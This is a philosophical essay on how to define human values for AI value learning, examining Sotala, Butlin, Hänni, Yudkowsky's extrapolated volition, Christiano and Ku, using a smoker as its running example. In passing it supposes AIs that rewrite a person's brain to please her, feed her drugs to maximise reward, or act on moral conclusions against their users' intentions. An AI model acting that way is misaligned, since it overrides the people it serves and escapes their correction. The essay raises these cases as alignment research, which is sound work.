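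The proposal does badly on the circularity test as an account of value, because it relies on standards being *appropriate* and on people agreeing to them under fair conditions. Jackson's mature folk morality has the same problem because it relies on "fair" debate. But Zhi-Xuan and co-authors aren't trying to define value in other terms. The behaviour test hardly applies either, since a good assistant could treat two women who act alike the same way, whatever each of them values. The psychological theory that the assistant needs would still come from researchers or its training text, and the standards would come from whoever took part in the negotiation.

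## Locating values by their role inside a brain or a trained model

Inverse planning infers which aims and mistakes would explain a person's behaviour. Researchers could instead study the person's brain and look for the state that plays the role of a value. Lewis expected scientists to identify mental states with brain states in this way, but they would need a description of the role detailed enough to guide the search.

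### Sotala's definition by affect

Kaj Sotala, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed such a description for value learning AIs to use. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016), he first argues that preferences are inadequate because they record only which option a person picks, not what led her to pick it.

One of his examples is a test in which a child sees a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and gets the treats from the tray she *doesn't* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. Their choices reveal a preference for fewer treats, which is surely not what they want.

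Sotala also objects that a bare record of preferences can't be extended to new circumstances. American law once gave landowners everything above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld this. Sotala suggests that the change was acceptable because landowners lost little and everyone gained new ways to travel. Someone who knew that landowners preferred to own the sky, but not why, could not have worked out that the change would be acceptable.

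Sotala's own definition uses the distinction between reward and value in reinforcement learning. If a cigarette brings a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, standing at the shop counter has a value of 0.9 and walking towards the shop has a value of 0.81, although neither brings any reward itself. Sotala argues that evolution made people find things such as food rewarding because these things helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. To learn efficiently from these rewards, a brain has to treat situations that lead to similar rewards as similar, even if they look different, and Sotala thinks that people's concepts do this. He defines human values as concepts that abstract over situations in which a person has received rewards, so that the person comes to value those situations for their own sake. He suggests that the brain records how valuable a concept is at least partly as affect,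 the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with thinking of it.

If affect does this job, it should influence choices, change with the body's needs, and spread from rewarding or painful events to whatever leads to them. Sotala cites some evidence for each. In one study, high-school students' feelings about images they associated with health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in those behaviours. Rats usually dislike very salty tastes, but they want and like them when their bodies lack salt. Someone who fears snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then grow anxious about any occasion when a friend might suggest one. This spread of anxiety resembles the way a learning program passes the value of a state back to the states before it.

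The evidence fits the definition but is a weak test of it. For example, the students' feelings may have resulted from their habits. Sotala says his framework is not yet specific enough to make new predictions.

A value learner built on the definition would first find out what a person finds rewarding. It would then map her concepts and the affect attached to each, and use this to rank outcomes. For an unfamiliar outcome, it would simulate her living with it and estimate how much reward she would receive. An AI that did only this might rewrite her brain so that everything pleased her. To prevent this, Sotala proposes that the AI also evaluate its actions by her present values and rule out any she would disapprove of.

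This safeguard depends on how someone describes the action to her, because affect attaches to concepts. The smoker may feel warmly about "help with willpower" and recoil from "a drug that changes my brain", although both could describe the same pill.

When a person's values conflict, the learner would predict which side would feel right to her after she had thought it through. Sotala accepts that the answer may depend on which conflict she considers first. He also suggests that an AI might nudge her towards values that are easier to satisfy, if her current values permit it.

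Sotala suggests that an addict's wish to quit might consist of negative affect attached to the concept of being a drug user. His definition can therefore distinguish a woman who wants to stop smoking from one who enjoys it and only talks of stopping. But the woman who wants to stop may also feel pleasure at the thought of her morning cigarette, in which case she values both smoking and not being a smoker. Sotala admits that he can't fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires.

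### Wanting without liking

Sotala bases his definition on affect even though he knows that people can want things they don't like. The best evidence for this comes from work on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. In the 1980s most researchers thought dopamine produced pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes the experiments that changed that view.

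Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Researchers used a toxin to destroy 98–99% of the dopamine in two regions of the rat brain, the nucleus accumbens and the dorsal striatum. The rats never again ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. Yet they still showed the usual signs of liking a sweet solution when researchers put it in their mouths. Aversion training could also make them dislike a sweet taste, so their faces still reflected changes in how much they liked something. In other experiments, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more without making them like it more.

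Robinson and Berridge conclude that dopamine produces "wanting", which they put in quotation marks to distinguish it from ordinary desire for a goal. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains that "wanting" depends less on a person's conscious goals than on cues she has learned to associate with a reward.

An observer who recorded only what the rats chose to eat would have missed the difference. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* points out that how much an animal eats depends on its motivation as well as its pleasure, whereas it doesn't have to pursue a taste delivered straight into its mouth. An inverse reinforcement learning program would probably infer that sugar was worth nothing to the rats. The experiment shows that choices are a poor guide to liking, but it doesn't show that two animals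 could act alike in *every* way and differ in what they like, because the rats' facial reactions are behaviour too.

People show a similar separation between wanting and liking. Lowering their dopamine reduces how much they say they want a drug or a food, but not how much they say they like it. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said that both were worthless and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

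According to Robinson and Berridge, repeated drug use can make a vulnerable person's dopamine system react more strongly to reminders of the drug, and the change can last for years. A smoker might then feel a powerful urge at the sight of a packet, get little pleasure from the cigarette, and sincerely want to stop. Her "wanting" (the urge), liking (the pleasure) and goal (to stop) would be three different states.

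Smokers don't always fit this pattern. In *Acute Phenylalanine/Tyrosine Depletion Reduces Motivation to Smoke Cigarettes Across Stages of Addiction*, Venugopalan, Casey and colleagues (2011) temporarily lowered dopamine production in abstaining smokers, who had to work harder for each successive reward. According to *Dopamine in the Brain*, the 47 participants fell into three groups, ranging from people who had smoked at most five cigarettes a day for under a year to people who had smoked ten or more for at least five years. With less dopamine, all three groups earned fewer nicotine cigarettes. This supports a link between dopamine and effort, but the link isn't peculiar to addiction, because the light smokers showed it too. But when daily smokers kept smoking during the test, a similar treatment increased their demand for cigarettes.

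*The Acute Effects of a Dopamine D3 Receptor Preferring Agonist on Motivation* (Lawn, Freeman and colleagues, 2017) compared 20 dependent smokers with 20 occasional ones. The dependent smokers worked harder for cigarettes but also liked them more. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* treats wanting without liking as an exception that appears mostly when drugs, experimenters or illness interfere with the dopamine system. So people can want something without liking it, but we can't assume that this is true of any particular smoker.

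This causes trouble for Sotala's choice of liking, which he bases on a preliminary conjecture that what people want without liking is closer to a compulsion than to a value. If the smoker greatly enjoys cigarettes and still wishes to stop, her liking conflicts with that wish just as her craving does. "Wanting" isn't always a compulsion either. The rats without dopamine would have starved next to food they liked, and a person in that condition might love her daughter and never go to see her.

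### Butlin on what an AI should learn

In *AI alignment and human reward*, Butlin (2021) observes that people value things in several ways. They have various kinds of desires and preferences, and if they learn by reinforcement, they also have reward functions. He asks which of these an AI should learn. The table applies his four groups to the smoker.

| Way of valuing | In the smoker |
|---|---|
| Dispositions to choose | She lights up every evening |
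| Evaluative attitudes, such as desires and judgements | She wants to stop and thinks smoking is bad for her |
| Values that her brain assigns to actions and outcomes | Reaching for the packet has a high learned value |
| Basic dispositions to treat things as valuable, such as a reward function | Illness is punishing, and nicotine may be rewarding |

Butlin puts Sotala's values in the third group. An AI that served values in the first group would buy a smoker cigarettes, and one that served values in the second would help her stop. He proposes that a set of someone's values is a good target for an AI only if a life that scored highly by those values would be good for that person. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life good, so he uses as a rough test a list of commonly accepted goods, including pleasure, friendship, knowledge and achievement. He is also wary of any target that would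 give a high score to life in Robert Nozick's Experience Machine, which supplies simulated experiences of whatever a person would enjoy.

Butlin then applies the test to reward functions. He uses "reward function" to mean a person's innate disposition to treat things as having value when she learns what to value. Food and some kinds of social contact are rewards in this sense, while she has to learn to value books, ice cream and particular friends. He calls the innate values her most fundamental ones because she learns the others from them.

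A life with a lot of reward might be good in many ways. It would include food, little physical suffering and, if high social reward requires real friends, good relationships. Achievement and knowledge seem more likely to be missing. But psychologists think people are naturally motivated to learn, explore and play, and some theorists explain this by saying that the brain rewards progress in learning. If so, a person whose life had a lot of reward would also develop her abilities.

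Butlin gives three reasons for pessimism:

- In the standard theory, the agent receives reward from its environment, but an animal's brain has to generate its own reward signals. On one interpretation, the learning agent is therefore a small part of the brain and the rest of the brain belongs to its environment. Electrical stimulation could then provide a life full of reward.
- Nobody is sure how pleasure is related to reward. If pleasure simply is reward, the Experience Machine would score very highly.
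- People seem to have several learning systems. If these use different reward functions, a person has no single reward function for an AI to learn, and if the theory is a bad model of human learning, she may have none at all.

The smoker's case shows why the first of these is serious. Nicotine, like other addictive drugs, acts directly on the dopamine system. An AI whose goal was to give her a lot of reward might therefore start with cigarettes and move on to stronger drugs.

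The post *Reward is not the optimization target* adds to this doubt by arguing that a program trained by reinforcement usually won't come to value reward itself, because reward strengthens whatever ways of thinking led to it and does not express how good an outcome is. If people are similar, rewards may have led a woman to love her friends, but she now values the friends themselves. It would be consistent with her values to refuse a machine that gave her more reward without them. Butlin's reward function might then explain how she came to have her values without specifying what they are.

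Learned values have the opposite problem, which is that they include too much. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy warn in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix ends with means, and de Font-Reaulx gives a similar warning. Sotala separates the two by counting a value as intrinsic if it would survive the loss of the reward it came from. But a fondness for the smell of tobacco might outlast the pleasure of smoking, and it would then count as intrinsic, just as love for a friend does.

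### Searching a neural network for the shape of a concept

Researchers can inspect and alter a trained neural network much more easily than a brain. In *Searching for a model's concepts by their shape*, Kaarel Hänni, writing for a group that included June Ku, proposed a way to search a network for concepts. He compares the method to Ramsey's way of defining terms. Researchers write down how some concepts relate to one another, then search the network for features that relate in the same way. A feature here is a quantity they can calculate fairly simply from the network's internal activity.

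Hänni's main example is a 2022 paper by Collin Burns and three co-authors, who looked for a language model's representation of truth without telling the search which sentences were true. If $t$ measures how true the model takes a sentence to be, on a scale from 0 to 1, then for any sentence $s$

$$t(s) + t(\text{not } s) = 1,$$

and one of the two numbers should be close to 1. The search found a feature that matched the actual truth of sentences fairly well.

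An ordinary Ramsey sentence allows any property as an occupant, however contrived. Hänni's search allows only features that the network has learned, and he hopes that most of these are reasonable concepts because they are useful to the network. This restriction partly replaces Lewis's appeal to natural properties, which served to rule out contrived occupants.

Other features can still meet both conditions. The researchers paired texts that ended in "Yes" with texts that ended in "No", so the feature of ending in "Yes" met them too, and the researchers had to remove it before searching. Falsehood fits as well as truth does, because replacing $t$ with $1 - t$ leaves both conditions satisfied. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same kind of reversal for preferences. A few labelled examples, such as "2 + 2 = 4", would rule out falsehood.

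To find what a model values, Hänni suggests looking for a feature $U$ that behaves like utility. If a lottery gives outcome $A$ with probability $q$ and outcome $B$ otherwise, then

$$U(\text{lottery}) = q\,U(A) + (1 - q)\,U(B).$$

Hänni points out that the expected amount of anything meets this condition. A model's estimate of how many cigarettes someone will smoke under each outcome has the form of a utility, whether or not the model cares about smoking. Hänni suggests training or prompting the model to make its preferences more prominent. He also mentions, as a very optimistic idea, searching for beliefs and goals together by how they jointly lead to action. His group had not run any of these experiments when he wrote. The success with truth is only weak evidence that the method would find values, since truth has strict logical relations to negation and inference, and values seem to have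 fewer such relations.

### Whether the state that drives behaviour is the one that matters

Requiring a link to action would exclude mere estimates. Researchers could test for this by changing a feature and seeing whether the model's choices changed. But the same test would pick out the smoker's dopamine-driven "wanting", which may not be what she values.

In folk psychology, a value plays several roles. It moves people to act, makes them pleased when they get what they value, and leads them to make plans for it and defend it when asked. Usually one thing seems to play all these roles, so people have little need to distinguish them. In the smoker, craving might move her to act, liking might make her pleased when she smokes, and her goal of stopping might be what she plans for and defends. Learning more about her brain would show in greater detail which state plays which role, but not which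 role matters most.

A functionalist can answer that the meaning of the word "value" settles this. Perhaps competent speakers who heard the whole story would agree that she values being free of cigarettes, because planning and defending are more central to valuing than craving is. We could find out by asking them. If they disagreed, we might have to say that "value" has no single occupant in her case. Either way, choosing an occupant for the word need not involve a normative judgement about how she ought to live.

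Choosing which values an AI should serve does involve a normative judgement. Sotala doesn't separate this choice from the question of how to define values, since he prefers liking because it seems to pick out the values that are "truly important for us". Butlin does separate them. His criterion depends on what would be *good* for a person, so it would fail the circularity test as a definition of value, but he offers it as a way to choose what an AI should serve. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, think it far from obvious that an AI should serve human preferences at all, and mention sociopaths and sadists. A perfect map of a sadist's brain might show that he wants, likes and endorses cruelty, but this would give an AI no reason to help him.

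Even to map values onto brain activity, researchers have to trust some of what people say. In *Neural Responses to Smoking Stimuli Are Influenced by Smokers' Attitudes*, Stippekohl, Winkler and colleagues (2012) scanned the brains of smokers who were content with their smoking and smokers who were not, grouping them by how they described themselves. A smoker who enjoyed smoking but said she was unhappy with it would have been put in the wrong group, and a brain pattern learned from these groups would reflect that error.

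## Yudkowsky's definition of value by extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, defines what is right as what a person would want if she knew more, reasoned better and understood herself better. He calls this her extrapolated volition. To work out the smoker's, he would start from her craving, her pleasure and her wish to stop, rather than choosing between them.

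Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* sets out the theory in detail. It is unsigned, but people who discuss it online credit it to Yudkowsky. In its simplest example, a friend asks you to fetch orange juice from the refrigerator. You find only lemonade and bring that, because you think she would have asked for it if she had known there was no orange juice. You have extrapolated her wishes by adding knowledge. You could also add arguments. A man who wants revenge on another family might change his mind after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilisation. Or you could add self-understanding, perhaps with self-control. Someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes may think he does it out of kindness, and give it up once he sees how bitter he is towards the people who wear them.

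To extrapolate the smoker's volition, we imagine that she knows her exact risk of illness, has heard the arguments for and against worrying about her old age, and can tell whether she buys cigarettes out of craving or for pleasure. Lewis's ideal conditions require only that she imagine the alternatives as fully as she can.

### Rightness and counting apples

Arbital starts from beliefs about rightness that people hold before they do any philosophy, and looks for something that would make those beliefs true. One candidate is a simple, non-natural property, like a tiny invisible tag on each right act. Arbital rejects this because no such tags exist, our brains couldn't detect them if they did, and it isn't clear why anyone should care about them.

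Yudkowsky proposes that value is a logical function, a rule that takes a description of a situation and returns a verdict. Counting is a simple example. There can be six apples on a table even though nothing on the table is labelled "six".

| Belief about rightness | Matching belief about the apples |
|---|---|
| People can be wrong about what is right | Someone can miscount the apples |
| An act can be wrong although nobody knows it | There are six apples even if nobody is looking |
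| People can improve their moral views | Someone can count again and correct herself |
| A pill that makes murder seem right doesn't make it right | A pill that makes someone see seven apples doesn't add one |
| Making paperclips can't be all that matters | The number of apples can't be a paperclip |

The function for rightness would be far more complicated. In *The Meaning of Right* (July 2008), Yudkowsky writes that it takes into account whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether people control their own lives, and much else. It also includes the arguments that would change a person's mind if they heard them. Nobody can write down their own function, because it is too large and they don't know most of what is in it.

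This procedure resembles Lewis's search for the best occupant of a role. The ordinary beliefs act as clauses, and the function is a better occupant than the tags because it satisfies more of them. The function doesn't satisfy the common belief that a valid moral argument must be able to persuade anyone who isn't making a mistake. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips could follow every argument against killing people and still kill them without making a reasoning error. Arbital gives up this belief because keeping it would mean that no moral argument is valid. Jackson and Pettit were willing to relax a clause for a similar reason.

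However, most of the beliefs in the table concern what *kind* of thing rightness is, and many functions are of that kind. A function that counted paperclips would satisfy the first four rows, since people can miscount paperclips and no pill changes how many there are. Only the last row rules it out, and that row would still allow thousands of other functions. Since the beliefs don't single out one function, the extrapolation must do it, starting from a particular person's mind.

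### Jackson's view and Yudkowsky's

Arbital lists Jackson's moral functionalism among the theory's closest antecedents. It also lists the ideal-adviser theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton, and the reflective equilibrium of John Rawls and Nelson Goodman, which is the kind of adjustment Jackson expects to produce mature folk morality. Jackson and Yudkowsky both start from people's current moral opinions, allow for improvement, and define "right" by the improved version. Both also answer Moore's open-question argument by denying that a correct definition has to be obvious.

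Jackson and Arbital differ about whose opinions count. Jackson uses the folk morality of a community, so a lone dissenter may be wrong because her neighbours' mature morality condemns what she approves of. Arbital identifies "right" with a function fixed for each person at a particular moment, so the dissenter is wrong only if her own extrapolated mind would disagree with her.

Jackson defines rightness as whatever property fits a network of clauses, but several properties may fit. Yudkowsky avoids this permutation problem by defining rightness as the result of running a process on a mind, though he then has to specify the process. Jackson is also analysing what moral words mean, whereas Arbital classes extrapolated volition as a mostly synthetic reduction, because nobody can discover her own starting state, or complete the extrapolation, by thinking about the word "right".

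Although the function depends on a person's mind, Yudkowsky denies that the pill would change what is right. The speaker's mind determines which function the word "right" names, but that function's output depends only on the situation. The word "eight" works in a similar way. There are eight planets, but if there had been nine, eight would still have been even. Philosophers call such a term a rigid designator, because it refers to the same thing even when we talk about how things might have been.

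Lewis considered a similar move for "value" and doubted that it helped much. A man who has taken the pill uses "right" to mean a different function, so when he says "murder is right", his sentence is true in his own language. Rigid designation lets us keep calling the murders wrong, but it doesn't show that the man is mistaken about anything. The philosopher Richard Chappell, in *All of RichardChappell's Comments + Replies*, also thinks that Yudkowsky has misunderstood rigid designation.

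### Valid arguments and self-control

"Reasoned better" looks like an unexplained normative phrase. Some things change people's minds without being good arguments, and Arbital gives the example of rotating spiral patterns that might hack a human brain. Arbital proposes to exclude these using the conditions we ourselves would endorse for distinguishing valid arguments from things that merely change our minds. What a person would endorse is a psychological fact, so this seems to remove the normative phrase.

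But we need to know when she would endorse the conditions. Let $s$ stand for her standards of argument and $E(s)$ for the standards she would endorse after reflecting according to $s$. We could require that her standards survive their own use:

$$s = E(s)$$

Many standards might meet this requirement. If she accepts whatever a certain prophet teaches, and he teaches that she should, she will always endorse his authority. If she insists on hearing every side, she may keep endorsing that standard too. We could choose between the two without using a normative word by starting from the standards she has now, but then someone who already follows the prophet would never stop following him.

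Self-control is harder to specify. Arbital acknowledges that it raises the question of which parts of the self *normatively* get to control the others. We probably want the smoker's wish to quit to control her craving. But if Huck Finn had more self-control before he heard any arguments against slavery, he might obey his conscience and hand Jim over. Lewis's higher-order desires wouldn't obviously help, since Huck may well want to want what his conscience demands. Until someone describes the right kind of self-control in other terms, this part of the definition fails the circularity test.

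The theory passes the behaviour test, but only because it extrapolates how a person decides as well as what she says. People take in facts and arguments through their senses, so two women who smoke and would act alike in every situation would also give the same replies after hearing the same information. But if we changed how they decide, by giving each woman's considered wishes more power over her cravings, the one who wants to stop smoking would stop and the one who enjoys it would carry on.

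### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, before he published this account of "right", Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where people's extrapolated wishes agree. What people wish to be like is a fact about their desires, so the word "wished" doesn't make this circular.

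Wishes agree, in Yudkowsky's sense, when many people's extrapolated volitions strongly support something, each person's volition on the matter is reasonably clear and predictable, and there is no strong disagreement. If humanity agreed only that adults should decide for themselves whether to smoke, the AI would leave the smoker alone. Yudkowsky also allowed that there might be nothing humanity as a whole could be said to want.

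The proposal could be disastrous even if the definition is true, because the AI might extrapolate badly. Acting on what people's informed wishes have in common might also be a fair compromise even if the definition is false. Arbital motivates the proposal partly with a thought experiment in which the ancient Greeks had to program such an AI. They would have told it to promote their own virtues, including a glorious death in battle, and later generations would have had to live with that. A programmer today who wrote her own values into an AI could make the same kind of mistake.

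### Christiano's specification

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this general strategy indirect normativity, which means giving an AI a procedure that determines its goal, rather than stating the goal directly. In 2012 Paul Christiano, then a graduate student in computer science, tried to specify such a procedure in purely mathematical terms.

His specification has two main ingredients. The first is an exact mathematical description of a particular person's brain. Researchers needn't write this out neuron by neuron. They could record a large amount of data about the person and define her as the simplest program that accounts for it. The second is a virtual environment in which this simulated person has an enormously powerful computer and as much time as she needs. She can study, run experiments, and simulate other people to argue with. At the end she writes down a utility function. If $H$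 is the description of the person and $W$ is the environment, the AI's goal is to maximise

$$U = \text{what } H \text{ finally writes in } W.$$

The AI never has to run this simulation, which would take far too much computing power. It can form beliefs about $U$ as a mathematician forms beliefs about a number she can't calculate. For example, it can expect that nearly anyone who thought about the matter would write a function that gives killing everybody a low score.

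Christiano doesn't have to define a valid argument or the right kind of self-control, because the simulated person decides how to think. His specification therefore does better than Yudkowsky's on the circularity test but worse on the behaviour test. Since $U$ depends only on what the person writes, two women who would act alike in every situation would write the same function, even if one was only writing what she thought doctors would like to read. This would be a serious fault in a definition of value, but Christiano was specifying a goal for a machine.

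His method also assumes that the simplest program that accounts for the data is a faithful copy of the person, and that she stays sane during what might feel like thousands of years in a virtual world. The environment $W$ is also a choice, and a different library or first visitor might lead her to a different $U$.

### Results that depend on the order

Yudkowsky's process may be just as sensitive to its details. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI, describes several possibilities in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*. In one, there are facts about the right way to turn someone's emotions and vague intuitions into consistent preferences. In another, there are no such facts, but each person would still reach one result by reflecting, and could reasonably call it her real values. In a third, her conclusions would depend on the order in which she met the arguments,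 or on whether she had coffee first. Dai places Yudkowsky's view in the first or second group. A commenter worried about how well AI will do philosophy returned to the list in 2025 and found the third possibility especially important.

Suppose the smoker hears an argument that she should care about her future self as much as her present one. If it convinces her, she may dismiss a later argument for living in the moment as an excuse. If she hears the argument for living in the moment first, she may dismiss the one about her future self as anxiety. Ten arguments can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and Yudkowsky's definition doesn't specify which order to use.

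He could say that something is right for her only if she would endorse it in every order, or nearly every order. This would probably cover not torturing people for fun, but it might not settle whether smoking is right for her. *The Meaning of Right* already makes a similar qualification, since it treats present values as approximating an ideal morality only to the extent that the extrapolation is coherent.

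Others suggest that a person begin with changes that she would accept on almost any view, such as getting enough sleep, and move slowly towards more doubtful ones. She might also keep a copy of her earlier self with the power to veto the result. The veto would guard against clever arguments for horrible conclusions, but it would also give her earlier self more authority, and somebody has to decide how much. If a slave-owner kept such a copy, it might veto a change of mind that we would call progress.

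### People who do not converge

Even if reflection led each person to a single result, different people might reach different results. Yudkowsky doesn't expect to persuade paperclip machines, but he has some hope that humans would agree, because their brains are so similar. If three people find a pie and argue about how to divide it, all of them will think of giving each person a third. He thinks that when two people argue about what is right, each is arguing for an approximation of what she would believe if she knew all the facts and had a million years to think. Those eventual beliefs might be much closer than their present ones, though he admits that they might not be.

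The similarity of human brains is some evidence that humans would agree, but it doesn't show how much they would agree. We can easily imagine that Michael Smith's two excellent philosophers, who understood each other's arguments and still disagreed, were both human.

Defenders of the theory reply that it could be true even if everyone's extrapolated volition were different. But then two neighbours arguing about euthanasia could each be right about a different function, and Horgan and Timmons's complaint about Sonya and Kano would apply to them too. Yudkowsky's answer to a psychopath who demands the whole pie is that fairness means a third each, whatever the psychopath thinks. But if the psychopath's extrapolated volition differs from ours, the theory implies that he uses moral words for something else, not that he has misjudged what is fair.

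Little agreement would also affect the 2004 proposal, because the AI would have few instructions and might do nothing. Doing nothing would be disappointing, but much safer than acting on the wishes of whoever built it.

### Whether the result has any authority

Critics also object that a definition of this kind is circular if the extrapolation includes moral knowledge. If it includes only facts, logic and self-understanding, they argue, we can still ask why anyone ought to do what her extrapolated self would want.

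In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky treats a question like "Why is happiness good?" as similar to "Why does 4 = 4?" When we replace "good" with what it stands for, we are asking why happiness belongs to a list that includes happiness. This may be a fair answer about things people already value, but it is less convincing about conclusions that a person would reach only after a million years and that might horrify her now.

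A better reply is that people want to improve their own judgement. Most would rather make an important decision after a night's sleep and with accurate information, which gives them a reason, by their own standards, to trust a somewhat better version of themselves. But people are also certain that nobody should torture their families, and probably more certain of this than they are that their moral views must be consistent. If someone learned that her reflection would lead her to approve of such torture, she could reasonably conclude that the reflection had gone wrong. So her wish for better judgement doesn't give her a reason to accept every conclusion she might reach by reflecting.

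The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares this kind of ethics to making a map with no territory. He doubts that an inquiry is a normal one if its endpoint makes its own conclusions true. *On the limits of idealized values* argues more generally that idealisation doesn't supply a privileged standard of value unless strong empirical assumptions hold. People can be wrong about how to get what they value, and can choose how much authority to give various hypothetical versions of themselves, but they must also partly create the selves they become.

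This criticism seems right if extrapolated volition is meant to be the final authority on how to live. The smoker could learn that one extrapolated self would stop and another would happily continue, and she would still have to decide which to listen to. The criticism is less damaging if we only want to know whether she is making a mistake now. If every plausible extrapolation ends with her wishing she had stopped, she has a strong reason to stop, even if none of them has special authority.

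### Building the theory into a machine

A philosopher who publishes a false theory can withdraw it, but a powerful AI might act on the theory before anyone notices the error. *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025) compares this danger to one in cryptography, where experts warn programmers not to rely on codes they have invented themselves. It warns people against being so confident in a new theory of ethics that they would build a highly consequential system around it, but it doesn't discourage them from thinking of new theories.

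Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal has a partial answer, because he intended it as a starting procedure that people's extrapolated wishes could replace. If better-informed people would reject the theory, the AI could learn this and adopt whatever they preferred. This would correct many mistakes, but not a mistake in the extrapolation itself. If the AI counted the prophet's teaching as a valid argument, the extrapolated people would vote to keep the prophet. Dai also takes seriously the possibility that there are facts about what every intelligent being should value. If extrapolated people failed to discover those facts, the AI wouldn't discover the error by consulting those people.

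Some people argue that we can avoid the problem by building an AI that does what its user intends. Suppose the head of a company tells such an AI to do what is right. If we asked her immediately afterwards, she would agree that "right" might include considerations she had never thought of, but deny that it gave extra weight to her friends or would change its meaning if power corrupted her. Her intention already allows for her ignorance and weakness, so an AI that served it would have to look for moral considerations she had missed. On this view, nobody needs a complete theory of ethics first, because the AI can do the remaining philosophy at least as well as we can.

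Defenders of this argument concede that it doesn't help if the user is cruel or selfish, or if earlier and weaker AI systems have already talked her into something absurd. Her intention may also be too vague, since her three answers are compatible with Jackson's definition, with Yudkowsky's, and with the view that moral facts have nothing to do with what anybody wants. The AI could ask her which she meant, but she may never have considered the question, and her answer could depend on how the AI explained it. Inferring intentions from behaviour, like inferring preferences, also requires assumptions about mistakes.

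*A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* argues that philosophers haven't settled what values are, so a philosophically competent AI should be uncertain about it too. It would then give some probability to theories on which it shouldn't completely follow human values or intentions, which seems incompatible with being fully aligned with them. This isn't a problem for an AI that has moral doubts but doesn't act on them, just as an accountant can doubt that his client's business is ethical and still do the accounts. But an AI ordered to do what is right has to act on its moral conclusions, so it does face the conflict.

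According to a comment on *Reminder: Morality is unsolved* (2025), we should not treat the philosophical problems of alignment as technical ones, whose solutions we can already see in outline and could reasonably hope AI will help complete. The comment describes the nature of ethics, and of philosophy itself, as the central problems. If this is correct, the head of the company may not be able to check the AI's work. If the AI told her that something she found appalling was right, she would need at least a rough theory of ethics to tell whether it had made a discovery or a mistake.

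## Ku's formal specification of an ethical goal function

Yudkowsky left open which arguments count as valid and how much self-control to add when extrapolating what a person wants. June Ku, a programmer with some background in academic philosophy, tried to fill gaps like these by writing the whole theory as code. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (Ku, 2019) introduces this code, MetaEthical.AI, which defines an ethical goal for an AI. An AI with this goal would find the beliefs and desires in each adult's brain, work out what each person would value if they followed their own standards for choosing values, and combine the answers.

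Ku is a functionalist who holds that physical states count as beliefs and desires "when they play the right role". In much of the program, Ku tries to describe that role exactly. Ku wrote the program in setlX, a little-known programming language based on set theory, partly because Ku had far more experience programming than writing mathematics, and partly because a compiler would catch some mistakes.

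### What the program takes for granted

Ku assumes that the AI has unlimited computing power and a full causal model of the world, including the physical workings of every adult's brain. A causal model, in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's sense, describes how each variable depends on others, so that one can work out the effects of changing one of them. Ku imagines an oracle that supplies the model, but thinks that detailed simulations of people's brains would probably also work.

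The introduction calls the project "AIXI for Friendliness". AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent, which no real computer could run. One reader commented that Ku's approach is just as unworkable in practice but might similarly serve as a model of the ideal.

Armstrong and Mindermann's imaginary observer also knows more than anyone could, because it has the smoker's complete policy. Ku's AI knows the mechanism that produces the policy too, so it can reject some accounts of her that predict everything she does.

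### When a brain implements a decision algorithm

The first task is to find the decision algorithm that a brain implements. A decision algorithm describes a person in terms of how likely she thinks things are and how much she prefers them, where a causal model describes only the physical states of her brain. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (Ku, 2019), an outline of the code in English, requires a function that translates brain states into states of the algorithm. There are then two routes from a brain state to a decision. We can let the brain run and translate the result, or translate first and let the algorithm run, and both routes must always lead to the same decision. If $b$ is a brain state, $\tau$ gives what the brain does next, $\delta$ gives what the algorithm does next, and $f$ is the translation, then

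$$f(\tau(b)) = \delta(f(b)) \quad\text{for every } b.$$

Suppose the smoker's brain has only three cells. Her sight cell is active when a packet of cigarettes is in view, and her tired cell is active when she has slept badly. Her hand cell is active whenever the sight cell has just been active, and it makes her take a cigarette. The tired cell affects nothing.

One translation maps an active sight cell to the belief that cigarettes are within reach and leaves out the tired cell. Its algorithm is to smoke if she believes she can. A rival translation uses the same algorithm but maps an active *tired* cell to that belief.

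| Brain state | Run the brain, then translate | Translate, then run the algorithm | The same with the rival translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet in view, tired | Smokes | Smokes | Smokes |
| Packet in view, rested | Smokes | Smokes | Doesn't smoke |
| No packet, tired | Doesn't smoke | Doesn't smoke | Smokes |
| No packet, rested | Doesn't smoke | Doesn't smoke | Doesn't smoke |

The rival fails in the second and third rows. It would fail even if she had happened to be tired exactly when she saw a packet, because the two routes must agree for every state her brain could be in.

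Ku takes this part of the theory from the philosopher David Chalmers, who was answering the worry that even a rock would implement any program, given a clever enough translation. Besides matching transitions, Chalmers requires that if a state of the program has several parts, these correspond to separate parts of the physical system. By this standard, the robot that copies the smoker from a table doesn't implement her decision algorithm, because no separate part of it corresponds to her belief that smoking is dangerous.

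### Scoring the candidates

Many algorithms can pass this test for one brain. Ku's outline chooses between them by four standards:

- **Compression.** The algorithm should give a much shorter description of how the brain works. If the toy brain had thirty irrelevant cells instead of one, a full table of its states would have about two billion rows, but "smoke if you believe you can" would be no longer.
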